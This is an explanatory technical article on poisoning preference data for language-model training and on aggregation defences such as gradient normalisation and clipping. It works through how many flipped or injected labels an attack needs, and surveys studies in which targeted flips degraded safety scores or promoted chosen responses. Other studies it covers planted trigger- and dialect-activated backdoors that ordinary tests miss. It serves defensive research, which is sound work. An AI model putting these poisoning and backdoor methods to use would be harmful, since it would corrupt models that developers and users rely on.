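# Robust aggregation of preference data against malicious annotators in multi-objective training

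## From many annotators' preferences to one model update

Robust aggregation of preference data is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many people's judgements while limiting how far any one of them can change the result. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have paid annotators, users and automated judges compare answers. Each source whose influence the developer wants to limit is a *contributor*. Some contributors make mistakes, some hold unusual views, and a few may lie to change the model's behaviour. Training converts each contributor's judgements into a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises its error on those judgements fastest. An *aggregation rule* combines these gradients into one, and the developer updates the model by moving its parameters a small step in the opposite direction. How far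 one dishonest contributor can change the model depends on that rule.

### From a comparison to a loss

The data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response someone preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt was a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

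To learn from such labels, a developer needs an assumption about where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

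A *reward model* is a network that estimates the hidden score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. They fit its parameters $\phi$ by making the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

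Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A false label in this pipeline corrupts the reward model and affects the policy only through that model's scores.

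Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the intermediate step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of the RLHF problem, in which the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy with no separate reward model:

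$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta \log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}, \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is above 1 when the policy makes a response more probable than the reference model does, so $z$ is positive when training has favoured the winner over the loser. For a single pair the gradient is

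$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v, \qquad v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

A step against this gradient makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest where the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. However, the same factor can give false labels more weight than true ones. If the model has already learned a pair well, with $z = 3$, a true label has a weight of about 0.05, while a flipped label pushes in the opposite direction with a weight of about 0.95. At that point, one false label offsets roughly twenty true ones on the same pair.

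### One gradient from each contributor

Let contributor $k$ supply $n_k$ pairs, and let $L_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on them. The total loss and the resulting update are

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \nabla L_k(\theta),$$

with non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to one and a step size $\eta$. A developer who simply shuffles everyone's pairs into one file has chosen weights without meaning to: each contributor's weight is then their share of the pairs, and someone who labelled 5% of the data has 5% of the say. In federated learning, where phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data, the choice is explicit. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, list dataset size, the "importance" of a user and plain equality as the usual options, and note that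 someone has to pick before training starts. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, put the general point in the language of voting: a loss function over many people's preferences is already a rule for collective choice. They cite earlier results that common preference-learning objectives amount to the Borda count, a rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each ballot.

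*Multi-objective training* treats several losses as separate objectives, rather than combining them in a fixed weighted sum, and looks for a model that performs as well as possible on all of them. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) brought this approach to neural networks that learn several tasks, where minimising a weighted sum had been the usual practice. The goal is a *Pareto optimal* point, where no other setting of the parameters does at least as well on every objective and better on some. A *Pareto stationary* point meets a weaker, local condition. Some weighted average of the gradients is zero there, so no small step improves every objective.

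With two objectives, we can picture the condition by drawing both gradients as arrows from the current point and joining their tips with a line segment. Every weighted average of the two gradients ends on that segment. If the segment misses the starting point, some small step lowers both losses. If it passes through the starting point, the gradients point in opposite directions or at least one is zero, and any step that lowers one loss fails to lower the other.

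For example, suppose one contributor's loss is $(\theta-1)^2$ and another's is $(\theta+1)^2$. The first wants $\theta = 1$, the second wants $\theta = -1$, and every value between them is Pareto optimal. At $\theta = 0.5$ the gradients are $-1$ and $3$, and weights of three quarters and one quarter bring their average to zero. An equal-weight average would give a gradient of 1 and move $\theta$ towards 0, which helps the second contributor but harms the first. The common-descent rules discussed later exclude such trades.

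Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain how the two conditions relate. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), a Pareto stationary point is also guaranteed to be one where no other point improves all the objectives at once, though it may not be Pareto optimal. Neural network losses are not convex, so for a language model this theory guarantees only stationarity. Neither condition tests whether contributors are honest. In the example, every point from $-1$ to $1$ satisfies both conditions, including the two ends, where one contributor gets everything they want. A malicious contributor's favourite model is also Pareto optimal if that contributor's loss counts as an objective.

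### What counts as an objective

A developer can form the objectives in two ways, and protection against malicious annotators depends on which one they use. The first gives each contributor a separate objective. Hu and colleagues do this in FedMGDA+, where each user's loss is an objective and the aggregation rule receives one gradient per user.

The second gives every criterion an objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a DPO loss and a gradient for each. If five hundred annotators labelled the helpfulness pairs, their judgements are already combined into one gradient before the aggregation rule is applied. When the method corrects for conflict between criteria, it clips each criterion's share of the correction to the weight the user assigned to that criterion.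 This preserves the user's intended trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness but does not limit any individual annotator's influence.

An aggregation rule can restrain only the gradients it receives separately. A theorem about "objectives" therefore protects against a dishonest annotator when each annotator is an objective, but may not when the objectives are criteria. This distinction also matters when applying a guarantee from one training setting to another. The rule treats each account as a separate contributor, so one person who controls ten accounts counts as ten contributors.

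### What an attacker can submit

*Preference poisoning* means flipping or adding preference labels to change the trained model. The weakest attacker can only flip labels on existing pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes these flips for a log-linear policy, a simplified model in which fixed features of a response, multiplied by the parameters, determine its probability. For this policy, $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and a flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta v$, whatever the current parameters are. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the shift has length at most $2\beta$. An attacker who wants training to end at a chosen target must cancel the gradient that the clean data produces there, which takes at least that gradient's length divided by $2\beta$ flips. For other policies, the shift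 generally changes during training.

An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom, because by writing the prompt and both responses, they also choose the direction of $v$. A user whose conversations become training data may be able to do this. But according to earlier theory that Yang and colleagues summarise, the number of pairs the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

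The strongest attacker skips the data and reports a gradient directly. Distributed computing calls a participant that may behave arbitrarily *Byzantine*, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to training. Its Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and what every honest worker has submitted, and they can coordinate with each other. This describes a hacked device in federated learning fairly well, but it describes an annotator choosing between two answers much less well, since the developer computes the gradient from that choice. A guarantee against Byzantine contributors still covers weaker attacks that flip or invent preference pairs, provided that each contributor supplies one gradient, because such pairs always produce some gradient. A guarantee against label flips does not cover Byzantine contributors.

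Proofs also rest on different assumptions about what the defender knows. In a later paper on defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that the defender has the possibly poisoned dataset and knows an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. The defender doesn't know which pairs were flipped and has no clean data to check against.

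### Malice, error, exaggeration and disagreement

Most odd-looking labels are probably not attacks. Annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a common statistical model gives each one a reliability number $a_k$:

$$P_k(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(a_k\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

An annotator with a large $a_k$ makes choices that closely follow the shared reward. One with $a_k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $a_k$ systematically picks the worse answer. Careless annotators add noise without aiming for a particular result, whereas a targeted attacker chooses which labels to falsify and can leave all the others correct.

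Strategic exaggeration lies somewhere between honesty and attack, because someone who exaggerates has a real preference but claims too much weight for it. Suppose ten people set the target length of an answer by averaging their requests. Nine ask for 100 words. The tenth wants 120, asks for 300, and gets exactly 120. An and Du describe how designers of learned auctions measure this incentive as regret, the largest gain a participant could make by misreporting while everyone else's report stays fixed.

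Honest disagreement is the hardest case because the right response depends on why the developer asked annotators for their preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case disagreement is noise and the designers may overrule it. They may supply *evidence*, in which case disagreement about a fact suggests that somebody is wrong, while disagreement about community standards is part of what the designers are trying to measure. Or they may hold some *authority* as representatives of the public, in which case a dissenting label is closer to a vote. The reliability model above fits the first role well but the third badly, because a person with different values has a different $r$, which no choice of $a_k$ can express in general.

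An attack makes contributors' gradients differ, but so does *heterogeneity*, which is real disagreement among honest contributors. A minority of sincere annotators and a group of colluding ones can submit the same gradients, so a rule that relies only on gradients to limit one group will limit the other equally.

### Influence, and why the average does not bound it

A definition that ignores motive avoids having to tell these people apart. The *influence* that an aggregation rule $A$ allows is the largest change in its output when one contributor's submission is replaced by any other:

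$$\sup_{k,\;g_1,\dots,g_m,\;g_k'} \big\|A(g_1,\dots,g_k,\dots,g_m) - A(g_1,\dots,g_k',\dots,g_m)\big\|.$$

The same idea applies to the final parameters of the trained model, but extending it from a single update takes further assumptions. In the paper on defence, Yang and colleagues show that if the attacked and clean gradients never differ by more than $\Delta$, the two training runs stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of each other, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Their result holds for log-linear policies whose training stays in a bounded region, and they warn that $\mu$ can be small, which makes the bound loose.

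The plain average fails already at the first step. Take ten contributors and a model with one parameter. Nine report a gradient of 1 and the tenth reports $-100$:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-100)}{10} = -9.1.$$

If the tenth contributor had honestly reported 1, the average would have been 1. Instead, that one contributor reversed the direction of the update and made it nine times as large. A report of $-1000$ would have given $-99.1$, and the contributor can force any average $U$ by reporting $10U - 9$. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that under any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the output equal any vector. Setting the attacker's weight to zero would prevent this, but it requires identifying the attacker.

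Some alternatives are worse. One proposal for fairness in federated learning minimises the largest individual loss instead of the average. Hu and colleagues observe in the FedMGDA+ paper that a malicious user can then take over training by adding a constant to their reported loss, because only the largest reported loss counts.

In the log-linear case, an attacker who can submit only labels has a bounded effect on the average. No pair's gradient is longer than $2\beta$, so neither is a contributor's average gradient, and replacing it moves the weighted sum by at most $4\beta w_k$. If weights follow the number of pairs, however, a contributor who can add pairs can raise $w_k$ and therefore the bound. A full language model has no such constant limit on gradient length, because $v$ is then the gradient of a neural network's log-probabilities, and its length varies across pairs and training steps.

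## What poisoned preference labels do to reward models and policies

For a log-linear policy, flipping one label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, and Yang and colleagues use this to work out when an attacker with a limited number of flips cannot succeed. But experiments on language models suggest that a few flips are enough when the attacker has a narrow goal, such as a high score for one response.

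### The effect of one flipped label

Take a single preference pair under DPO. With the true label, its gradient is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))v$, where $z$ is positive if training has favoured the winner over the loser. Flipping the label swaps winner and loser, which reverses the signs of both $z$ and $v$. Since $1-\sigma(-z) = \sigma(z)$, the gradient becomes $\beta\sigma(z)v$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

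$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v = \beta v.$$

The two weights always add up to one, so the total change is $\beta v$ no matter how well the model has learned the pair. At the start of training, when $z = 0$, each weight is 0.5.

For a log-linear policy, $v$ is also constant. The log-probability of a response is $\psi(x,y)^\top\theta$ minus a normalising term that depends only on the prompt, where $\psi(x,y)$ is the response's feature vector. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normalising term cancels and

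$$v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l).$$

The parameters $\theta$ no longer appear. Yang and colleagues keep the two responses in a fixed order and record the preference as a label $o$ of $+1$ or $-1$, so they write the shift as $o$ times $\beta$ times the feature difference.

For a neural network, the shift is still exactly $\beta v$ at any given moment, but $v$ changes as the parameters do. Similarly, flipping a label in a reward model's training data shifts the gradient by the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, which is constant if the reward is linear in fixed features. The policy trained on the reward model may respond in a more complicated way, because training it adds a second stage of optimisation.

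### How many flips an attack needs

To count flips, Yang and colleagues use a loss that sums over all pairs, rather than averaging, and adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference parameters. This loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. Suppose the attacker wants that minimum to be at $\theta^\dagger$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point. Flipping the pairs in a set $F$ adds their shifts to the gradient, so the attack succeeds exactly when

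$$\sum_{i\in F} \beta v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

With feature vectors of length at most 1, no shift is longer than $2\beta$, so a sum of $|F|$ shifts can't be longer than $2\beta|F|$. Therefore

$$|F| \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

If $g^\dagger$ has length 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least $20/0.2 = 100$ flips. An attacker who accepts a gradient of length 4 at the target, rather than zero, needs at least 80 flips. The trained parameters then end up within $4/m$ of the target, where $m$ measures the curvature of the loss.

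Under the formula, a developer can defend a model by lowering $\beta$ if $g^\dagger$ is fixed. But the clean pairs' contribution to $g^\dagger$ also contains a factor of $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ weakens the effect of the true labels as well as the false ones.

The bound is also optimistic for the attacker. Exactly 100 flips would be enough only if all 100 shifts had the maximum length and pointed in the same direction. Yang and colleagues give two conditions that take the actual directions into account, and either one rules out every attack with $K$ flips or fewer:

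$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|S\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + c\,K(K-1)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's tolerance, $S$ is the matrix whose columns are the possible shifts, and $\|S\|$ is the largest factor by which $S$ can stretch a vector. $B$ is the length of the longest shift. The coherence $c$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. It is 1 if some pair of shifts lies along the same line and 0 if all the shifts are at right angles to each other.

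In the example above, $B$ is at most 0.2. With $c = 1$ and no tolerance, the second condition gives the same limit as before and rules out attacks with fewer than 100 flips. With $c = 0.2$, it rules out all attacks with up to 221 flips. Varied data therefore make a given target harder to reach.

If neither condition holds, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The conditions also apply to only one target at a time, and checking them requires the gradient of the clean data, which a developer with a possibly poisoned dataset doesn't have.

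Yang and colleagues tested their theory on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They represented each response with features from DistilBERT, a small language encoder whose parameters they kept fixed, and trained a log-linear policy on 20,000 pairs. They then drew smaller subsets, chose some labels to flip, and defined the attacker's target as the result of those flips. They used two methods to work backwards from the target to the flips. One treats this as a search for the nearest point on a lattice, and the other chooses flips greedily.

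In a subset of 50 pairs with 7 flips, both methods found exactly those seven. Retraining on the attacked labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by the total difference in probabilities. The policies from the recovered and the original flips differed by about 0.012. In subsets of 401 pairs with 10 flips, the greedy method did better when the researchers selected pairs with dissimilar shifts. Similar shifts add up to a stronger attack but make the right flips harder to tell apart.

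These experiments show that the search can work, but not how often an attacker with their own target would find a feasible attack, because the researchers built feasibility into every trial. The researchers also didn't attack a model that writes text. Even when the search missed many of the original flips, the retrained policies remained similar, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small training subsets.

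### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many added preference pairs are enough to bring the trained policy close to one the attacker chose, across all prompts. It assumes the attacker knows the full training set-up and can find two responses with any desired feature difference.

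The simplest case is RLHF with a linear reward and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $\omega^\dagger$ be reward parameters that make the attacker's policy optimal, and let $\nabla\ell(\omega^\dagger)$ be the gradient of the clean reward loss there. Each added pair can offset the product $\omega^{\dagger\top}\nabla\ell(\omega^\dagger)$ by at most about 0.28, the maximum of $u/(1+e^u)$, where $u$ is the reward gap that $\omega^\dagger$ assigns to the pair. Pairs with very small or very large gaps have little effect, in the latter case because the model already fits their labels. If the product has size 50, the attacker can succeed with 180 identical pairs.

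More clean data usually make that product larger, because every clean pair contributes to it. Nika and colleagues show that, for both RHLF and DPO, adding pairs in proportion to the size of the clean dataset is enough to produce the attacker's policy. If the clean data already lead to that policy, the attacker doesn't need to add any pairs.

Yang and colleagues describe this proportional number as necessary, but the theorems show only that it is sufficient. The lower bound for DPO is

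$$\hat n \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil - n,$$

where $\hat n$ is the number of added pairs, $n$ is the number of clean ones, $\xi$ is the constant of about 0.28, and $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance on the parameters. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the expression in round brackets is 20. The first term is then 1,438. With 1,000 clean pairs, the attacker must add at least 438. With 2,000, the bound is negative and rules out nothing. It gets weaker as the clean dataset grows, so it can't support a claim that large datasets are safe.

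Nika and colleagues use the same lower bound to compare DPO with RLHF. They conclude that DPO resists an attack better than RLHF as the attacker's policy gets further from the reference policy, because DPO tends to stay closer to the reference. They warn that the bound is meaningful only if the attacker's policy is far from the reference or the clean dataset is small.

This theory concerns an attacker who wants to dictate the whole policy. Most of the attacks in the experiments below have narrower goals, so their needing far fewer false labels does not contradict the theory.

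### Random errors and chosen ones

Randomly flipped labels do much less damage than the same number of carefully chosen ones. At the start of DPO training, each true label contributes $-\frac{1}{2}\beta v$ to the gradient of the loss, where $v$ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response. Flipping a random 5% of labels shrinks the expected total by 10% but leaves its direction unchanged. An attacker can instead choose pairs whose flips shift the gradient in the same direction.

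In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing which preference labels to flip when poisoning a reward model. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels and retrained. Their own method uses safety-related features inside a clean reward model to find the pairs that most strongly reward safe behaviour, and flips those labels. The other two methods were random flips and a rule based on the difference between the two responses' reward scores, taken from earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues on poisoning attacks on DPO.

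The scores below are from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after Shi and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels.

| How the labels were chosen | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

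Random flips lowered chat scores by about five points and safety scores by at most one. Flips chosen by reward difference lowered both, so a developer who checked only chat quality would have noticed the damage. Flips chosen by safety features lowered safety scores by about 20 points, while chat scores stayed slightly above their starting level. That small rise probably means little, since randomly flipping 0.5% of labels also raised the 1B model's chat score, to 91.9.

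Even flipping 0.5% of labels, or about 500 pairs, reduced the safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 86.9 for the larger one. A safety test would have shown the damage, so the attack evades evaluation only if the developer doesn't test the quality it targets.

### Promoting one response

A narrower attack tries to raise or lower the score of a single response. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can flip labels but can't change the responses. A promotion attack tries to maximize the number of other responses that score no higher than the target. A demotion attack aims for the opposite.

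The language-model experiment used a LLaMA reward model with 7 billion parameters and the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs. The attack tried to promote the response that the clean model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest, which made both tasks as hard as possible. In each case, it selected pairs containing responses similar to the target response and flipped their labels.

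Both attacks reached a 100% success rate with only 0.3% of the labels flipped, or roughly 90 pairs, and accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to repetition in the data. The dataset covers a fairly small set of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain the same or nearly the same response, and flipping the labels on those pairs is very effective. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, so how much the result varies between runs is unknown.

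They then used poisoned reward models to train policies with RLHF, this time choosing the target at random instead of using the lowest-scoring response. Without an attack, the policy chose the target less than 1% of the time. With 1%, 3% and 5% of the labels flipped, it did so 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time. The attack therefore also affected the policy, although the random target may have been easier to promote than the lowest-scoring response.

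Results varied more in the experiments outside language models, which used five independent runs. On product comparisons derived from Amazon ratings, the best attack succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 100% of the time with 5%. With a linear reward model on the same data, 100% success required flipping 10% of the labels. In simulated robot control, promotion attacks with 10% of labels flipped succeeded about 90% of the time in one environment but only just over half the time in two others. On Atari games, the best attack succeeded almost 50% of the time with 5% flipped. The 0.3% result came from one repetitive dataset, so other preference data could be considerably harder to poison.

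Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning in any of these settings. A promotion attack changes comparisons involving one response, and those comparisons may be a very small part of the test set. People also disagree about preferences, so a developer may attribute a small drop in accuracy to ordinary disagreement. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points would not necessarily make anyone doubt the data.

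Standard defences against other kinds of poisoning didn't help much either. In the language-model experiment, removing statistical outliers, removing the pairs with the highest loss, and randomising labels did not significantly reduce the attack's success, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. Randomisation worked better on the Amazon data. With 10% of labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion. Loss-based filtering may have failed because the flipped pairs resemble each other, so a flexible model can learn them as a consistent pattern, which lowers their loss.

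### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Backdoors are harder to notice than promoted responses because a poisoned model can behave normally on every prompt in an ordinary test set.

In an early attack, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024), Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preference data to plant backdoors, or hidden behaviour, in language models. Best-of-Venom, another early attack, injected new preference pairs rather than changing existing labels. Nika and colleagues cite both among the experiments that motivated their theory.

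Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, summarise two more attacks. In the first, RankPoison, a malicious annotator flips preference labels so that longer responses win. The trained models wrote noticeably longer answers without losing much alignment on other prompts. In the backdoor version, the models wrote unusually long answers only when a prompt started with a trigger word. An evaluation that tracked response length would catch the version without a trigger, but it would catch the backdoor only if some test prompts started with the trigger word.

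The second, PoisonBench, covers many models and two attack goals. In content injection, the attacker wants responses to mention a particular brand or politician. In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants the model to become worse in a specific way, such as less helpful, when a trigger is present. The effect of poisoning was log-linear in the poisoned share of the data. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, each doubling adds roughly the same amount, and the first few poisoned pairs matter most. Poisoned models also responded to variations of the trigger that weren't in the training data, so a developer can't rely on searching the data for one fixed phrase.

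A trigger can be a dialect as well as a word. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English that were paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. With about 1% of the examples poisoned, the 1B model became markedly more toxic when prompted in the dialect, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. A test set written entirely in standard English would therefore miss most of the damage. The experiment poisoned example answers instead of preference labels, so it shows only what kind of trigger is possible.

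### Count, fraction and model size

Enlarging a dataset with honest labels makes an attack harder if the attacker must falsify a fixed share of the labels, but not if a fixed number is enough.

In the log-linear theory, whether an attacker needs more flips as the dataset grows depends on how the clean gradient at the target, $g^\dagger$, grows. If $\|g^\dagger\|$ is 20 with 10,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, or 1% of the data. Doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles the clean data's contribution to $g^\dagger$, so the minimum rises to about 200 flips, which is still 1%. But if the new pairs are unrelated to the target, they may add almost nothing to the gradient there, and 100 flips could still be enough. The number of flips needed for a promotion attack may therefore depend on how many honest pairs involve responses similar to the promoted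 one, rather than on the size of the whole dataset.

The main experiments can't separate the effect of the number of flipped labels from the effect of their share, because Wu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both vary the share while keeping the dataset the same size. A direct test would keep the number of flipped labels fixed and add honest ones.

There is little evidence about larger models trained on poisoned preferences. In the SAFER experiments, 5% targeted flips reduced safety by 20.5 points in the 1B reward model and 19.7 in the 3B one, which doesn't suggest that size matters much over that range. Abbas and colleagues, who trained on instructions rather than preferences, saw a stronger effect in their larger model. They cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues in which a 72B model learned hidden harmful behaviour from mild poisoning much more easily than a 1.5B model. Larger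 models may well be more vulnerable to poisoned preferences too, but results from instruction training and two small reward models are not enough to establish this.

### From labels to annotators

A few malicious annotators may be enough to poison a preference dataset. Wu and colleagues point out that the full safety dataset behind their language-model experiment contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If the annotators did equal amounts of work, four would control nearly 6% of the data, and one would control 1.4%. Both shares are larger than the 1% of poisoned labels that made the trained policy choose the target response 93% of the time.

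However, one dishonest annotator would have a harder job than the attacker in that experiment. The simulated attacker could choose the most useful labels to falsify from the entire dataset, whereas an annotator can falsify labels only for the pairs they receive, and few of those may involve the target. The researchers tested a similar restriction in the robot-control and Atari tasks by giving the attacker access to only part of the data, and success rates fell fairly slowly. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the language model.

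In log-linear DPO, an annotator who labelled $n_k$ pairs can shift the summed gradient by at most $2\beta n_k$, whichever labels they falsify, and the final parameters by at most $2\beta n_k/m$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 pairs, the gradient limit is 20, so an annotator with fewer than 100 pairs, acting alone, could not carry out the attack in the earlier example.

Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting many annotators, giving each a small part of the data, and having several people label the same pair so that the majority can overrule a false label.

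## Normalising each contributor's gradient

A plain average fails because a contributor can submit a gradient of any length. Gradient normalisation rescales every contributor's gradient to length one before the developer combines them, so one contributor can change the update only by a small, fixed amount. However, they still choose the direction of the change, and someone with several accounts can make that change once from each account.

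### The bound on one contributor

At each update, the developer computes contributor $k$'s gradient $g_k$, averaged over that contributor's preference pairs. They divide it by its length and average the results:

$$u_k = \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|}, \qquad A(g_1,\dots,g_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k.$$

A gradient of zero has no direction, so it stays zero. A contributor with 500 pairs supplies one vector of length one if the developer averages their gradients before normalising, but 500 such vectors if the developer normalises each pair's gradient separately.

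In the earlier example of nine reports of 1 and one of $-100$, normalisation changes the tenth report to $-1$, so the average is 0.8. The average would also be 0.8 if the tenth report were $-1000$.

To prove the general bound, suppose contributor $j$ replaces their submission and everyone else's stays the same. The other terms cancel, so

$$\|A - A'\| = \frac{1}{m}\,\|u_j - u_j'\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\big(\|u_j\| + \|u_j'\|\big) \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}.$$

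The change reaches $2/m$ when the two submissions point in opposite directions, as in the example, where the average moved from 1 to 0.8. With equal weights, $q$ contributors acting together can move the average by at most $2q/m$. With unequal fixed weights, the bound for a single contributor $j$ is $2w_j$.

The proof assumes nothing about the loss, so it covers a full language model as well as a log-linear policy. It does require the developer to fix the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the gradients, one new submission can change everyone's weight, and then the other terms no longer cancel. The bound applies to the combined gradient. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ turns it into a parameter change of at most $2\eta/m$, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate afterwards and can enlarge the change.

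### Clipping

Clipping is a milder way to limit length. It shortens gradients longer than a threshold $C$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g_k) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_k\|}\right) g_k.$$

By the same argument, one contributor can move the average by at most $2C/m$. The protection this gives depends on how large $C$ is relative to the honest gradients. If, late in training, nine honest contributors each have a gradient of 0.05 and the attacker submits $-1$, clipping with $C = 1$ changes nothing. The average is then $(0.45 - 1)/10 = -0.055$, which has the wrong sign, whereas normalisation gives 0.8 again.

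A developer who clips has to keep choosing a suitable clipping threshold $C$. *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) cites less tuning as an advantage of normalisation. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) replaced clipping with normalisation in federated learning, so that every update has length exactly $C$.

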